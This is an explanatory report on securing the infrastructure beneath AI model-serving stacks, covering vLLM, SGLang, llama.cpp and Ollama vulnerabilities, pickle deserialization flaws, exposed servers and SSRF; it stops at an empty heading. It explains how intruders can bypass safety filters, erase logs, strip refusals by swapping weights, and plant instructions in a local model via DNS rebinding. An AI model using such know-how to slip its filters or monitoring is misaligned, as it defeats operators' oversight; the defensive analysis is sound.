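# Securing the infrastructure beneath AI systems: attack surfaces, control-plane isolation and patching in model-serving stacks

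## What software and hardware run beneath an AI model?

Securing AI infrastructure means protecting the software and machines that run an AI model, which is a separate task from making the model behave well. A language model is stored as files of numbers called weights. Other programs load these files onto graphics processors (GPUs), pass users' text to the model and return its replies. The serving stack is all the software and hardware between a user's request and the model's answer. Most of it is ordinary computing infrastructure, including web gateways, Linux machines, network switches and a few hundred open-source packages. A flaw in any of it can expose the weights, users' conversations or the machines, even if the model behaves well.

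### One request, from gateway to answer

A small model fits on one computer, but large services spread their models over a cluster of machines, called nodes, and a chat message passes through many programs. Red Hat (2026) traced one such message through llm-d, an open-source serving system that runs on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is software that places programs on the nodes of a cluster and restarts them when they fail. In its annual survey, CNCF (2026), the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, found that 66% of organizations hosting generative AI models use it for some or all of their inference, the work of producing answers.

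In Red Hat's trace, the message first reaches the cloud provider's load balancer, then a gateway, which matches the requested web address to a model. The gateway holds the message while another program, the endpoint picker, chooses which copy of the model should handle it. The picker compares each copy's queue and checks which copy has already processed the same opening text, since that copy can skip part of the work. The gateway then forwards the message to the chosen copy.

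The chosen copy runs inside an inference engine, the software that loads a model onto GPUs and generates its output. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines. An engine runs as several processes. According to vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, an API server receives the message and splits the text into tokens, the word fragments that the model works with. An engine core schedules requests and manages memory. Each GPU has a worker process that holds weights and does the arithmetic. Running one model across four GPUs on a machine takes six processes, and running four copies across eight GPUs takes 17.

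The largest models do not fit on one GPU, or even on one server. An example from vLLM is a model with 405 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 810 gigabytes. If the weights are split across 16 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, each GPU's worker loads roughly 50 gigabytes. Servers commonly hold eight such GPUs, so the model's workers run on two servers and must exchange intermediate results over the network for every token of the answer.

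A model generates text in two phases. During prefill, the engine processes the whole prompt and stores intermediate results in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. NVIDIA's *Overall Architecture* describes Dynamo, a serving system that can assign the two phases to different workers so that operators can scale each one separately. One worker builds the KV cache. A router then picks a second worker, which receives the cache directly from the first GPU's memory over whichever fast link connects them, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Flow*. The tokens stream back through a frontend that turns them into text.

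The cache can remain after the model has finished its answer. In the systems described in llm-d's *Architecture*, cached blocks can move from GPU memory to ordinary memory or solid-state disks, and one server can fetch blocks from another. Data derived from a private conversation may therefore sit in several places after the user has closed the window.

### What lies under the engine

A cluster needs software to decide which node runs which program. In Kubernetes, a small group of programs manages the worker nodes. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* lists among them an API server that receives instructions, a database that stores the cluster's state, and a scheduler that assigns programs to nodes. An agent on every node keeps the assigned programs running. Ray, which spreads Python programs over many machines, and Slurm, the usual job queue on research clusters, do comparable work. Ray is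 designed on the assumption that everyone who can connect to the cluster is trustworthy.

On each node, a container runtime starts each program in a container, which has its own view of files and network but shares the node's operating system with the other containers. The GPU driver, a privileged part of that operating system, passes work from the containers to the GPUs. The network fabric connects the GPUs, using links such as NVLink inside a server and InfiniBand or fast Ethernet between servers.

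The baseboard management controller, a small computer on the server's motherboard, is the lowest layer. CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes it as separate from the operating system and able to manage the machine remotely even when the system is shut down. Administrators use it to restart servers, open a remote console and replace firmware. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a common AI server, relies on one. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 flaws in a widely deployed controller firmware and nine working exploits. Starting from the controller, the company's attack researchers gained control of the server's operating system without a login for it. AMI, which makes the firmware, then released fixes.

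*Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) counted 83,659 of these controllers that answered a scan of public internet addresses, although few operators would choose to expose them. The count covers servers of every kind and doesn't separate out GPU servers, so it shows only how often operators neglect this layer in general.

### Data plane and control plane

A system's data plane carries users' requests and answers. It includes the gateway that forwards messages and the workers that pass a KV cache to each other. The control plane determines what runs where, with which permissions and which model. It includes the Kubernetes API server and Dynamo's planner, which monitors the load and sends workers commands to grow or shrink capacity.

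The distinction matters because outside users must be able to reach the data plane, while only a small group of administrators and programs needs the control plane. In Red Hat's deployment, the gateway, which is the most exposed part, has no access to the Kubernetes API. The endpoint picker can read the list of running programs but cannot create, change or delete any. An intruder who took over the gateway would see the traffic passing through it but would need another flaw to control the cluster.

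The separation is weaker in the engine. According to vLLM's *Security*, the web server that accepts chat requests also accepts commands that pause generation or update the model's weights, and the engine's API key does not protect those commands. An operator who forwards all traffic to the engine therefore exposes part of the control plane along with the chat service. vLLM's developers recommend placing a proxy in front of the engine that forwards only requests to the addresses users need.

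*Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same pair of terms within a single server, where code on the ordinary processor issues instructions (control) and the GPU works on the data. In this narrower sense, as in the wider one, control code that never reads users' data can still send it to the wrong place.

### The vocabulary of flaws

A trust boundary is a point where a system must check the input it receives because it has no good reason to trust the sender. The gateway sits on an obvious trust boundary. Less obvious ones lie between tenants (customers or teams that share the same machines) and between a downloaded model file and the program that opens it. The attack surface is every point where an attacker can send input to a system. The glossary entry *attack surface* from NIST, the US standards institute, also counts the points where an attacker can take data out. Remote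 code execution is a flaw that lets someone run their own program on another person's machine over a network. It is usually the worst kind of flaw because the attacker's program gains every permission of the program it subverts.

Publicly known flaws get a CVE identifier so that vendors and operators can refer to the same problem. CVSS scores their severity from 0 to 10. A KEV catalog lists flaws that attackers have used, and CISA keeps the best-known one. For example, *CVE-2024-54085*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), records a flaw in AMI's controller firmware that lets a remote attacker bypass the login. The Hacker News (2025) reported a CVSS score of 10.0 for the flaw. CISA added it to its catalog on June 25, 2025, and set July 16 as the deadline for action.

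The score and the catalog measure different things, and neither is enough to decide what a given operator should fix first. A flaw scored 10 in a controller on an isolated network may matter less than one scored 7 at the gateway. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* sets three conditions for listing a flaw in the catalog: a CVE identifier, reliable evidence of use in attacks, and a clear remedy. A failed attack on a decoy machine counts as use, but published attack code alone does not. A flaw's absence from the catalog is therefore weak evidence that it is safe. Attackers may have ignored it or used it undetected, or it may not have a remedy yet.

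### What an intruder gains

| Layer | What control of it offers |
|---|---|
| Gateway | Prompts and answers in transit; free computing time |
| Inference engine and workers | Prompts in memory and in the KV cache; the worker's share of the weights; credentials; altered answers |
| Container runtime and GPU driver | The contents of every container on the node |
| Network fabric | Intermediate data, caches and weights that cross it unencrypted |
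| Cluster scheduler | The power to run programs across the cluster, read stored credentials and replace the model being served |
| Management controller | Control of the whole server, below the operating system |

Computing time is the simplest thing for an attacker to steal. Someone who can reach a vLLM server directly can get answers from it without credentials, through endpoints that the API key doesn't protect, while the owner pays for the GPUs.

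Users' prompts are more valuable, and they can leak without an attacker. Shi and colleagues cite a 2023 caching bug that showed some ChatGPT users other people's chat titles and histories. They then caused a similar leak deliberately, using a known remote code execution flaw in older releases of vLLM to make the engine use the first user's cached data for everybody. Two simulated users, Alice and Bob, each sent a greeting with their own name, and both received a reply addressed to Alice. The test was tiny, but larger servers have everything the mechanism needs.

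Credentials held by the engine can give access to the systems around it. When vLLM runs across several nodes with Ray, it copies the lead process's settings to the workers by default, except for a few worker-specific ones and any the operator has excluded. Those settings often include access keys for cloud storage or a model repository, so a key that an administrator gave to one process can end up on every node.

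In the 16-GPU example, a thief who compromises a single worker gets only a sixteenth of the model's weights. But the storage key the workers used to load their shares may give access to all 810 gigabytes.

Tampering with the model is perhaps the hardest attack to notice. A server with altered weights, or with a small add-on file (an adapter) that shifts the model's behavior, still answers most questions as before. By contrast, stolen computing time shows up on a bill, and users complain when a server crashes.

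### Why filters and logs fall with the machine

Operators commonly use safety filters to screen a model's prompts and answers, and keep logs of both. These measures work against people outside the system. But if a filter runs on the same node as the engine, anyone with administrator rights on that node can stop it, edit its rules, or leave it running and send prompts straight to the engine. Moving the filter to the gateway does not solve this, because an intruder behind the gateway can reach the engine without passing through the filter. The model's trained refusal of dangerous requests is stored in its weights, so anyone who can replace the weights can remove it.

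Logs have the same weakness, because whoever controls a node also controls what it records and what it later deletes. Shi and colleagues' attack moves data from one user to another entirely inside the GPU, which conventional monitoring does not cover. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) points out that antivirus and host monitoring run above the management controller, and that an intruder in the controller could survive a reinstallation of the operating system.

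vLLM's developers advise logging at the proxy in front of the engine. If the proxy runs on a separate machine, and no credential on the engine's node can erase its records, that log outlasts a break-in at the engine. It still contains nothing about requests that started behind it.

### How this differs from an ordinary web service

An online shop also runs on gateways, containers and a cluster scheduler, but its software tends to be older and to change more slowly than model-serving software. Shi and colleagues counted about 7,500 code changes to vLLM within a year and 5,000 to SGLang, and found that vLLM loads 244 libraries. They also found 31 CVEs for vLLM (146,000 lines of code) and 18 for PyTorch, the machine-learning library beneath it (2.4 million lines). CVE counts depend on how hard people have looked for flaws, so they don't show which program is safer. But frequent code changes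 and newly found flaws do mean a steady stream of updates for operators, and any update may introduce a flaw as well as fix one.

GPUs are expensive, so to keep them busy, engines process many users' requests in one batch and reuse cached work between them. This means that different users' data is handled together. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sends an engine many overlapping requests, varies the timing, and watches for crashes, delays and corrupted answers. It replays suspicious cases to rule out chance. The tool found 15 potential vulnerabilities in vLLM and SGLang, and the engines' developers have confirmed 10 of them. In one case, a user's answer contained a value from someone else's request. In another, a single user's permitted request made others wait 1,361 times as long for their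 first token, and then stalled them completely. All of these problems came from valid requests by ordinary clients, and tests that send one request at a time would have missed them. High utilization also makes repairs disruptive, since a restart interrupts users and forces the workers to load the weights again.

A shop takes in text and pictures, but an AI operator also takes in model files and datasets, often from public repositories. Some of their formats can run code when a program opens them. The vLLM engine also loads the contents of its cache directories without checking their integrity, so anyone who can write to those directories may be able to run code in the engine.

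The links between workers are designed mainly for speed, because a delay on them slows every token. PyTorch's system for communication between machines, which vLLM uses, omits authorization "for performance reasons" and sends messages unencrypted. vLLM's developers call traffic between nodes insecure by default and tell operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. The trust boundary is then the edge of the whole cluster, so little stops an intruder who is already inside.

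## Why can one machine in a serving cluster run code on another?

The nodes of a serving cluster may exchange data for every token they produce. Several widely used engines have shipped with code that runs any program included in an incoming message. An intruder on one node, or an outsider who can reach the right network port, can use this kind of flaw to take over other nodes. Since 2024, security researchers have reported such flaws in nine serving projects, including vLLM, SGLang and NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM.

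### What the nodes send each other

Nodes need to exchange data when they split a model's weights, divide prefill and decode between them, or reuse each other's KV caches. *Introducing the Valkey Large Object Module* (Subbarao, McGehee and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared store for KV caches that every GPU server can read. LMCache, an open-source program, manages the caches in GPU memory, the server's main memory and the store. A single object in the store can take up hundreds of megabytes.

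Most of this traffic is tensors, which are large arrays of numbers. The rest is small messages that describe the tensors or tell another node what to do with them. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2016* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source flaws, describes this split in V0, vLLM's older engine. When several nodes shared the arithmetic within each layer of a model, the lead node sent the tensors through PyTorch's package for distributed computing and the accompanying metadata through a messaging library called ZeroMQ.

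A receiver can copy a tensor into memory more or less as it arrives. But the small messages start out as Python objects with named fields and nested parts, so the sender has to convert them to bytes and the receiver has to rebuild the objects from those bytes. An attacker's code can run during this rebuilding step, which is called deserialization.

### Why reading a pickle can run code

Python's built-in format for saving and sending objects is called pickle. According to CERT/CC, a center at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, a pickle holds both data and instructions for rebuilding the object. Python carries out those instructions as it reads the pickle. To rebuild a date, for example, Python finds the date-making function named in the pickle and calls it with the stored numbers. Legitimate programs write pickles that name harmless functions, but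 by default a pickle can name almost any function on the receiving machine, including those that start other programs.

JSON is a plain data format with no way to express an instruction to run code, so reading a JSON message doesn't run anything the sender chose. A message can contain only text, numbers, true or false, an empty value, lists and named fields. A date arrives as text, and the receiving program's own code converts it to a date if needed. The sender can still put a wrong or absurd value in a field, so the receiver should check the values before using them.

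Checking a pickled message after unpickling it is too late, because unpickling runs any code inside the message. VulnCheck's *LMDeploy Remote Code Execution via Unsafe Pickle Deserialization* describes this mistake in LMDeploy, another inference engine. One node could send another a request to free cache space, and the receiver checked that the message was the right type of request only after unpickling it.

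A safe message format doesn't protect a server if the message contains a pickle. LMCache's nodes exchanged messages in MessagePack, a compact format similar to JSON. According to OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), one extension to the format passed its contents to pickle, which let a stranger run code on the server.

### How the flaw spread through copied code

In 2024, researchers at Oligo Security, which sells protection against this kind of attack, found a flaw (CVE-2024-50050) in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on its models. Llama Stack received messages through a ZeroMQ convenience function that unpickles whatever arrives, and the connection required no login. Meta replaced pickle with a JSON-based format that October.

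Oligo's researchers then found nearly identical code in other serving projects, and published the pattern in November 2025 under the name ShadowMQ. In SGLang, the vulnerable file opened with the comment "Adapted from vLLM". Modular had borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang for its Max server. This is good evidence of copying among those three. Oligo noticed the flaw first in Llama Stack, but that doesn't show it originated there. Some developers may have made the same mistake independently, because the convenience function is easy to find and its documentation contains little warning of the danger.

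| Project | Identifier | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with a JSON-based format |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the old engine unrepaired; its successor doesn't have the flaw |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that messages come from a holder of a secret key |
| Modular Max | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with MessagePack |
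| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve | None | No repair by the time of Oligo's report |
| SGLang | None at the time | Incomplete repair |

Sarathi-Serve is a research framework, so its unpatched flaw probably affects few services. SGLang matters more, since its developers list xAI, LinkedIn and several large cloud providers among its adopters. SGLang's maintainers acknowledged Oligo's analysis, but flaws of the same kind kept appearing in other parts of the program.

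In March 2026, CERT/CC disclosed two flaws of this kind in SGLang, one in the optional module that generates images and other media and one in an optional feature that moves part of the model's input processing to separate workers. According to Orca Security, the affected message broker accepted connections on every network interface by default, and no fix existed when Orca published its account of the flaws. SGLang's developers fixed both in version 0.5.10. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14890* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, described another unprotected pickle connection, in a backup system for models that split their layers into specialized parts. Evidently the developers either did not search for all such connections when they repaired one, or missed some.

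Projects outside Oligo's list had the flaw too. OSV's *CVE-2026-26210* (2026) records it in the scheduler of KTransformers, an engine that splits a model's work between GPUs and CPUs. With LMDeploy and LMCache, this brings the total to nine affected projects.

Oligo's researchers also scanned the internet and found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to anyone, some of which clearly belonged to production inference servers. The figure is hard to interpret because plenty of software outside AI uses ZeroMQ, and an open connection is dangerous only if the program behind it unpickles what it receives. But the scan shows that some operators have exposed links meant for private networks to the public internet.

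### A private address that the software ignored

An operator can also follow the instructions and still be exposed, as happened with CVE-2025-47277, a flaw in one of vLLM's optional methods for transferring KV caches between nodes.

Suppose a GPU server had two network interfaces, one on a private network that only the GPU servers used and one on the company's general network. vLLM's cache-transfer feature, PyNcclPipe, had a setting for the address it should use, and the operator entered the private one. To coordinate the transfer, vLLM then opened a TCPStore, a small PyTorch service that processes use to share information.

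According to OSV's *CVE-2025-47277* (2025), PyTorch used the address only on the client side, to tell other processes where to connect, while the TCPStore server listened on every interface, whatever address it received. The other GPU servers connected over the private network as planned, so an operator testing the feature would have seen it work. But the same port also accepted connections from the company's general network.

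vLLM kept pickled objects in the store, so an attacker with access to it could run code on the node, as one of vLLM's developers noted in vLLM's *[Security] Document StatelessProcessGroup security concerns*. An open port would have mattered less if the store had held only plain data. The operator had treated the private network as a trust boundary, but the running software did not enforce it.

PyTorch's developers intended the TCPStore to listen on all network interfaces and did not change it. vLLM 0.8.5 works around this by opening the socket on the address the operator chose and then passing it to PyTorch.

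The flaw has a CVSS score of 9.8, which assumes that an attacker can reach the service. Red Hat's *RHSB-2025-001 vLLM Distributed KV cache features* (2025) rates it only "Moderate", based on whether Red Hat's own customers were exposed. Red Hat found that exposure required four conditions at once: the old V0 engine, the PyNcclPipe feature in an affected version, a node connected to another network, and an operator who relied on the address setting to block outside connections. None of its products met these conditions by default. The lower rating was probably more accurate for most vLLM users, but where all four conditions held, the flaw was critical and the operator had no sign of it.

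### The maintainers' case

PyTorch's developers do not consider any of this a flaw in PyTorch. PyTorch's *Security Policy* says that the distributed features are for internal communication only, warns that anybody with access to the network can run code with the permissions of the user who started PyTorch, and lists this among the issues the project does not treat as vulnerabilities. Debian, a Linux distribution that packages PyTorch, also dismissed a reported deserialization flaw in PyTorch's feature for calling functions on other machines. Debian's *CVE-2024-48063* marks it as a non-issue because the documentation already restricted the feature to internal use. Ray's developers place a similar trust in the network.

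The argument for leaving out checks on the links between machines is reasonable, because checks slow responses and would seem to add little if only the cluster's own nodes can reach the network.

However, PyTorch's policy gives no figure for the slowdown, which surely depends on what is being checked. Encrypting hundreds of megabytes of cached data takes substantial computation, but reading a short control message as JSON instead of pickle is unlikely to add much time compared with the arithmetic on the GPUs. Llama Stack, Modular Max, LMDeploy and LMCache have all replaced pickle on such links, so their developers found the slowdown acceptable.

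vLLM's developers gave a more practical reason when they declined to repair CVE-2025-30165, the flaw in Oligo's list. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* (2026), they considered the repair "fairly invasive". It would have changed the V0 engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0, and it would have helped only operators who split a model's layers across several nodes, which the developers did not expect to be common. They told those operators to use a secure network. Oligo counts the flaw as fixed because the new default engine doesn't have it. That is true for operators who moved to the new engine, but anyone who switched the old one back on kept the flaw. OSV lists every release from 0.5.2 to 0.9.2 as affected.

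It was probably a sensible use of the developers' time. But the advice to isolate the network helps less against this flaw than it seems to. The secondary nodes connected to the lead node and unpickled the data it sent, so an intruder who had taken over the lead node could run code on all of them. A private network doesn't prevent this, since the lead node has to be on it. The developers also noted that an attacker on the same local network might redirect the traffic and pose as the lead node.

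### What happens to the private network in practice

The argument for leaving links unprotected depends on operators keeping them private, which some software has made difficult. vLLM's integration with Mooncake, a system for moving KV caches between nodes, carried pickled messages. Corgea's *vLLM Allows Remote Code Execution via Mooncake Integration* notes that vLLM opened these links on every interface, with no setting to restrict them to a private network. Operators who wanted to follow the documentation needed a firewall outside vLLM. OSV's *PYSEC-2025-42* (2025) lists version 0.8.5 as the fix.

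Running everything on one machine doesn't remove the problem. vLLM uses PyTorch's distributed package even on a single host, and the package may open a TCPStore on all of that host's network interfaces. An operator with only one GPU server may not think to look for a service meant for clusters.

LMCache provides the clearest test, because its default setting was safe. Its cache can run as a separate server that several workers share, and by default this server accepts connections only from the same machine. To share the cache between machines, an operator has to give the server an address that other machines can reach. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that the project's own Kubernetes example made the server listen on every network interface. The server had no login and unpickled one type of message, and in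 the official container images it ran as root, the account with full administrative rights.

JFrog, a software security company, disclosed this flaw as CVE-2026-105192 on October 7, 2026, with a severity score of 9.8. The flaw had been present since version 0.3.9, released a year earlier, and had no fix when it was disclosed. On October 16, OffSeq recorded a fix in version 0.5.6. The developers removed pickle, limited messages to approved types, stopped the containers from running as root and changed the example deployments to accept only local connections.

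A firewall or the cluster's own network rules may still block outsiders from reaching a server that listens on every interface, and nobody has published a count of LMCache servers that attackers could reach. But operators often start from an example and change only what they must. An unsafe example can therefore undo a safe default for operators who share caches between machines, the people who need that protection.

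The day before JFrog's disclosure, a GitHub user filed six more reports about LMCache. Some alleged that one tenant could read another's cached data without logging in. The maintainers had not confirmed any of the six when The Hacker News wrote about them. One report concerned an administration server that listened on every network interface in version 0.5.5. The developers had already restricted it to the local machine in test versions of the next release.

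### A memory error in llama.cpp

Removing pickle does not make an open link safe. The engine llama.cpp, which many people use to run models on their own computers, is written in C and C++. Its optional remote procedure call (RPC) server lets one machine pass parts of a model's work to others. On November 26, 2026, the security company VulnCheck disclosed CVE-2026-137567, a flaw in this server that could let anyone who can connect to it run code.

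The cause was an out-of-bounds write, in which the program wrote data outside the memory set aside for it. Faisal (2026) explains in *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* that the server normally checked that a copied tensor would fit in its destination, but skipped the check in an edge case involving empty tensors. By overwriting other parts of the program's memory, an attacker could then crash the server or take control of it. The flaw affects builds b11450 to b12657, but only on machines that run the RPC server. The developers released a fixed build two days before the disclosure.

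Faisal gives a score of 9.8, while ThreatRoundup's *CVE-2026-137567* (2026) gives 9.3 on a newer version of the CVSS scale. Neither reports any public attack code, and the flaw was not in CISA's KEV catalog in late November.

With pickle, the receiver runs the sender's instructions because the format is designed that way, so changing the format removes the vulnerability on that link. A memory error is a mistake in one particular check, so fixing it may leave others elsewhere. llama.cpp's RPC server is an example. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-34159* (2026) describes a similar skipped check that the developers fixed in the spring. In August, Lutra Security's *llama.cpp Use-After-Free in RPC GRAPH_RECOMPUTE Handler* (2026) recorded a different kind of error, in which the server kept using memory it had already released.

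Two days later, someone reported that the spring repair had been too narrow. The repair rejected one kind of bad message but left other fields in the same message unchecked, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026). The project's issue tracker automatically closed the report because nobody had responded to it. The November flaw was the third critical one in the component in about five weeks, according to an analysis that Faisal cites.

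llama.cpp's documentation calls the RPC server "fragile and insecure" and tells users never to run it on an open network. This warning is franker than most, but llama.cpp, like PyTorch, leaves protection to the network. Although the llama.cpp and pickle flaws have little in common technically, in both cases the server accepted messages from anyone who could connect.

### Comparing the repairs

Replacing pickle with a plain data format is the most effective fix for the deserialization flaws, because it works no matter who sends the message. A compromised node can still send false data, but the receiver won't run code by reading it. LMDeploy's developers switched to JSON and now check every field. An analysis titled *CVE-2026-76850* notes that the new code also logs and skips malformed messages, so they can't shut down the receiver. But switching formats can make upgrades harder. LMCache's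 fix changed its message format, so operators probably have to update every machine that shares the cache at the same time.

NVIDIA's fix for TensorRT-LLM checks the sender with an HMAC, a short code computed from the message and a secret key. The receiver recomputes the code with its own copy of the key and rejects the message if the two codes differ. This keeps out attackers who can reach the port but don't have the key, provided the receiver checks the code before deserializing the message. It offers much less protection against an intruder on a worker, because the worker needs the key to send its own messages. Encrypting the link also stops eavesdroppers from reading prompts or caches in transit, which an HMAC doesn't do.

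Authentication can also fail if an attacker controls where a connection goes. In LMDeploy, a web request could set the address the engine connected to. *CVE-2026-76850* argues that turning on ZeroMQ's own authentication would not have been enough, because the engine would have authenticated itself to whatever machine the request named.

Local binding, which means accepting connections only on a chosen address, doesn't slow the service. When all the processes run on one machine and the service listens only there, local binding blocks remote attackers completely. When the nodes have to talk to each other, it can at most limit the service to one network, and even that may not help much in Kubernetes. Red Hat runs vLLM in pods (groups of containers that share a network address) with a single network interface. Because there is no second interface to exclude, the address setting can't keep anyone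 out, so Red Hat advises operators to use the cluster's network rules instead.

These firewalls and network rules are the quickest of the four measures to apply, and the only one that needs no change to the serving software or its settings. vLLM recommends blocking all incoming connections except those to the port that serves users' requests, and opening the internal ports only to trusted machines. The rules can be awkward to write. In the V0 engine, for instance, the lead node used a random port for its broadcasts, so an operator could not simply specify it in advance. A firewall also lowers the risk without removing it, as The Hacker News reports of the LMCache flaw, because any machine that can still connect can run code.

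## What can an outsider reach through the public interface?

Firewalls can close a cluster's internal ports, but the port that serves users has to stay open. On some servers a stranger can use it without logging in. Even where the login works, a customer can send a video that breaks the program reading it, make the server fetch from an address on its own network, or ask for more work than the machine can do.

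### Servers without a login

Many people run open models with Ollama, a program that downloads a model and serves it from their own computer. Its local interface has no login. By default this does little harm, because Ollama accepts connections only from the same machine. Changing one setting opens it to the network, and then anyone who finds the port can use the models, copy them or add new ones.

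Operators can expose an Ollama server by accident, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*. Ollama's own example for Docker, a tool that runs programs in containers, opens the server's port to other machines. A rule in ufw, a common Linux firewall, doesn't block access to the port, because Docker routes traffic around ufw.

The security company Rapid7 scanned for open Ollama servers on November 10, 2026, and found 7,675. Its researchers read each server's list of models and sent no prompts. On 4,209 servers (54.8%), the list included entries that strangers had probably left. The most common were markers, which appeared on 3,091 servers. Some markers had the server's own address in their names, and some had been there since June. On 1,817 servers, someone had loaded a model from a bare IP address. Such a download shows the owner of that address that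 the server accepts commands from strangers and can open outgoing connections.

On 55 servers, the entries contained encoded paths to files such as password lists and cloud settings. The paths show which files the intruders wanted, but not that they got them. The method resembles an exploit of a flaw that Ollama's developers fixed in version 0.1.34, but Rapid7 doesn't know which versions the servers ran. The overall count of intrusions could be too high, because an owner may have added an odd-looking model, or too low, because a stranger who only sent prompts leaves no entry in the list.

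Other scans give very different totals. In January, The Hacker News (2026) reported about 175,000 open Ollama servers. That count came from the research project behind SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, which worked with the scanning company Censys. Rapid7 counted servers on a single day, while a survey that adds up addresses over a longer period includes every server that was open at any point in it, so the difference doesn't show that owners have closed their servers.

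Censys (2026) reported in October that exposed AI infrastructure had grown by 63% in nine months. Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, describes a scan by Mysterium VPN that found 36,769 AI endpoints, only 2% of which required a web login. Results also depend on the search method. Intruder searched public logs of website certificates for names beginning with "ai" or "llm" and collected just over two million hosts. This method misses servers that have only an IP address, such as a forgotten test server.

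Attackers find such servers quickly. *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoys that imitated Ollama, vLLM and the gateway program LiteLLM. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three quarters of the requests only checked what was available, for example by asking for a list of models. Only about 6% of the addresses ever asked a model to generate output. Most visitors were apparently building lists of usable servers.

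A web page can also reach a private server. The Hacker News' *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a Windows setup of NVIDIA's NemoClaw software that left Ollama's interface open without a login. The owner only had to visit a malicious page, which could then use DNS rebinding to plant lasting instructions in the model. DNS rebinding makes a browser treat a private address as part of the page's own site.

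### An API key that covers some paths

vLLM's API key doesn't cover every way of getting answers, because vLLM checks it only on certain paths, the part of a web address after the server's name. According to vLLM's developers, the key protects paths that begin with one of three prefixes, including those that imitate OpenAI's interface. One unprotected path exists for compatibility with Amazon's SageMaker service, and several others score or classify text. An operator who tests the usual chat path without a key sees a refusal and may reasonably conclude that the whole server is protected.

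vLLM also has an optional second interface, gRPC, on a separate port. It has no login and no encryption, and the API key doesn't apply to it. Plugins can add further paths, which need their own login check if they fall outside the three prefixes.

For more than a year of releases, an outsider could also get past the key on the paths that it does cover. X41, a security firm, found the flaw in a source code audit. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.1 and lists every vLLM version from 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0 as affected. vLLM's login check relied on Starlette, a Python web framework, which trusted what the web server in front of it passed on. GitLab classes the weakness as an inconsistent interpretation of web requests, in which two programs read the same request differently. As a result, the request that one program checks for permission can differ from the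 one that the other carries out.

Many other programs depend on Starlette. On September 2, CISA added a Starlette flaw, CVE-2026-48710, to its KEV catalog, along with one in LiteLLM, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). CISA's notice, which the Czech site viry.cz reproduces, describes the same class of weakness that GitLab gives for vLLM. The Starlette flaw probably caused vLLM's bypass, although this connection appears in neither entry. An operator who searched the catalog for "vLLM" would not have found the Starlette flaw.

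### Pictures and videos as input

Models that accept images and video need decoders, which are often large C programs that handle dozens of formats. A bug in a decoder can let a file overwrite the program's memory.

OX Security's *Millions of AI Servers at Risk* explains how two flaws in vLLM, recorded together as CVE-2026-22778, let an outsider take over a server by sending it a link to a video. Operating systems place a program's data at random addresses, so an attacker who can overwrite memory usually doesn't know which address to target. But vLLM's error message for an invalid image included a real memory address, which narrowed the search considerably. The second flaw, in a JPEG 2000 decoder, allowed an out-of-bounds write, the same kind of error as in llama.cpp. With the leaked address, an attacker could turn this into remote code execution.

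vLLM's developers had not written the decoder. It belonged to FFmpeg, a video library, which came bundled inside OpenCV, the image library that vLLM uses. An operator who checked only vLLM's direct dependencies would have seen OpenCV and missed FFmpeg. Version 0.14.1 removed the addresses from the error messages and moved to a repaired OpenCV. OX advised operators who could not update to switch off video models.

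The headline about millions of servers is doubtful. OX cites more than three million downloads of vLLM a month, but one operator can download a package many times. The takeover also worked only on servers that offered a video model to users, and OX does not say how many of these there are.

Triton, NVIDIA's general-purpose inference server, had a similar weakness. In August 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz disclosed a chain of flaws that began with an error message containing the name of a private memory region. A public feature that let clients share memory with the server accepted this name without checking whether the region belonged to the client. An attacker without a login could then read and write memory that only Triton's own processes should have used, and from there take control of the server. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in release 25.07.

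In both cases, an error message showed outsiders a detail that only the server's developers needed. Operators can easily replace detailed messages with generic ones and keep the full text in their own logs. Doing so wouldn't have fixed the memory errors, but it would have made both attacks harder.

### Links that the server follows

Instead of uploading a picture, a user can often send its web address, and the engine then fetches the picture. The request comes from inside the operator's network, so it can reach machines that the user can't. Making a server send requests to such machines is called server-side request forgery (SSRF).

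The most valuable target is often the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address that gives a rented machine information about itself and, in many setups, its temporary credentials. vLLM's developers warn that without restrictions, a user can make the engine send requests to this service or other internal ones. They recommend that operators set a list of permitted domains and stop vLLM from following redirects, since a permitted site could redirect the request to a forbidden address. The same list applies to links in batch jobs that transcribe or translate audio.

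A list of allowed hosts works well for a company that keeps all its pictures on its own storage server. A public assistant that offers to look at any picture on the web needs instead to fetch files from a machine with no route to the internal network.

Users may also get the model to make the request for them. vLLM can give models a demonstration tool that runs Python code in a container, which is not isolated from the operator's network by default. The model writes the code, but text from a user or a web page can influence it. The list of permitted media domains does not restrict this code. The tool is off by default, and vLLM's developers recommend a stricter sandbox for real services.

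### Small requests that use up memory

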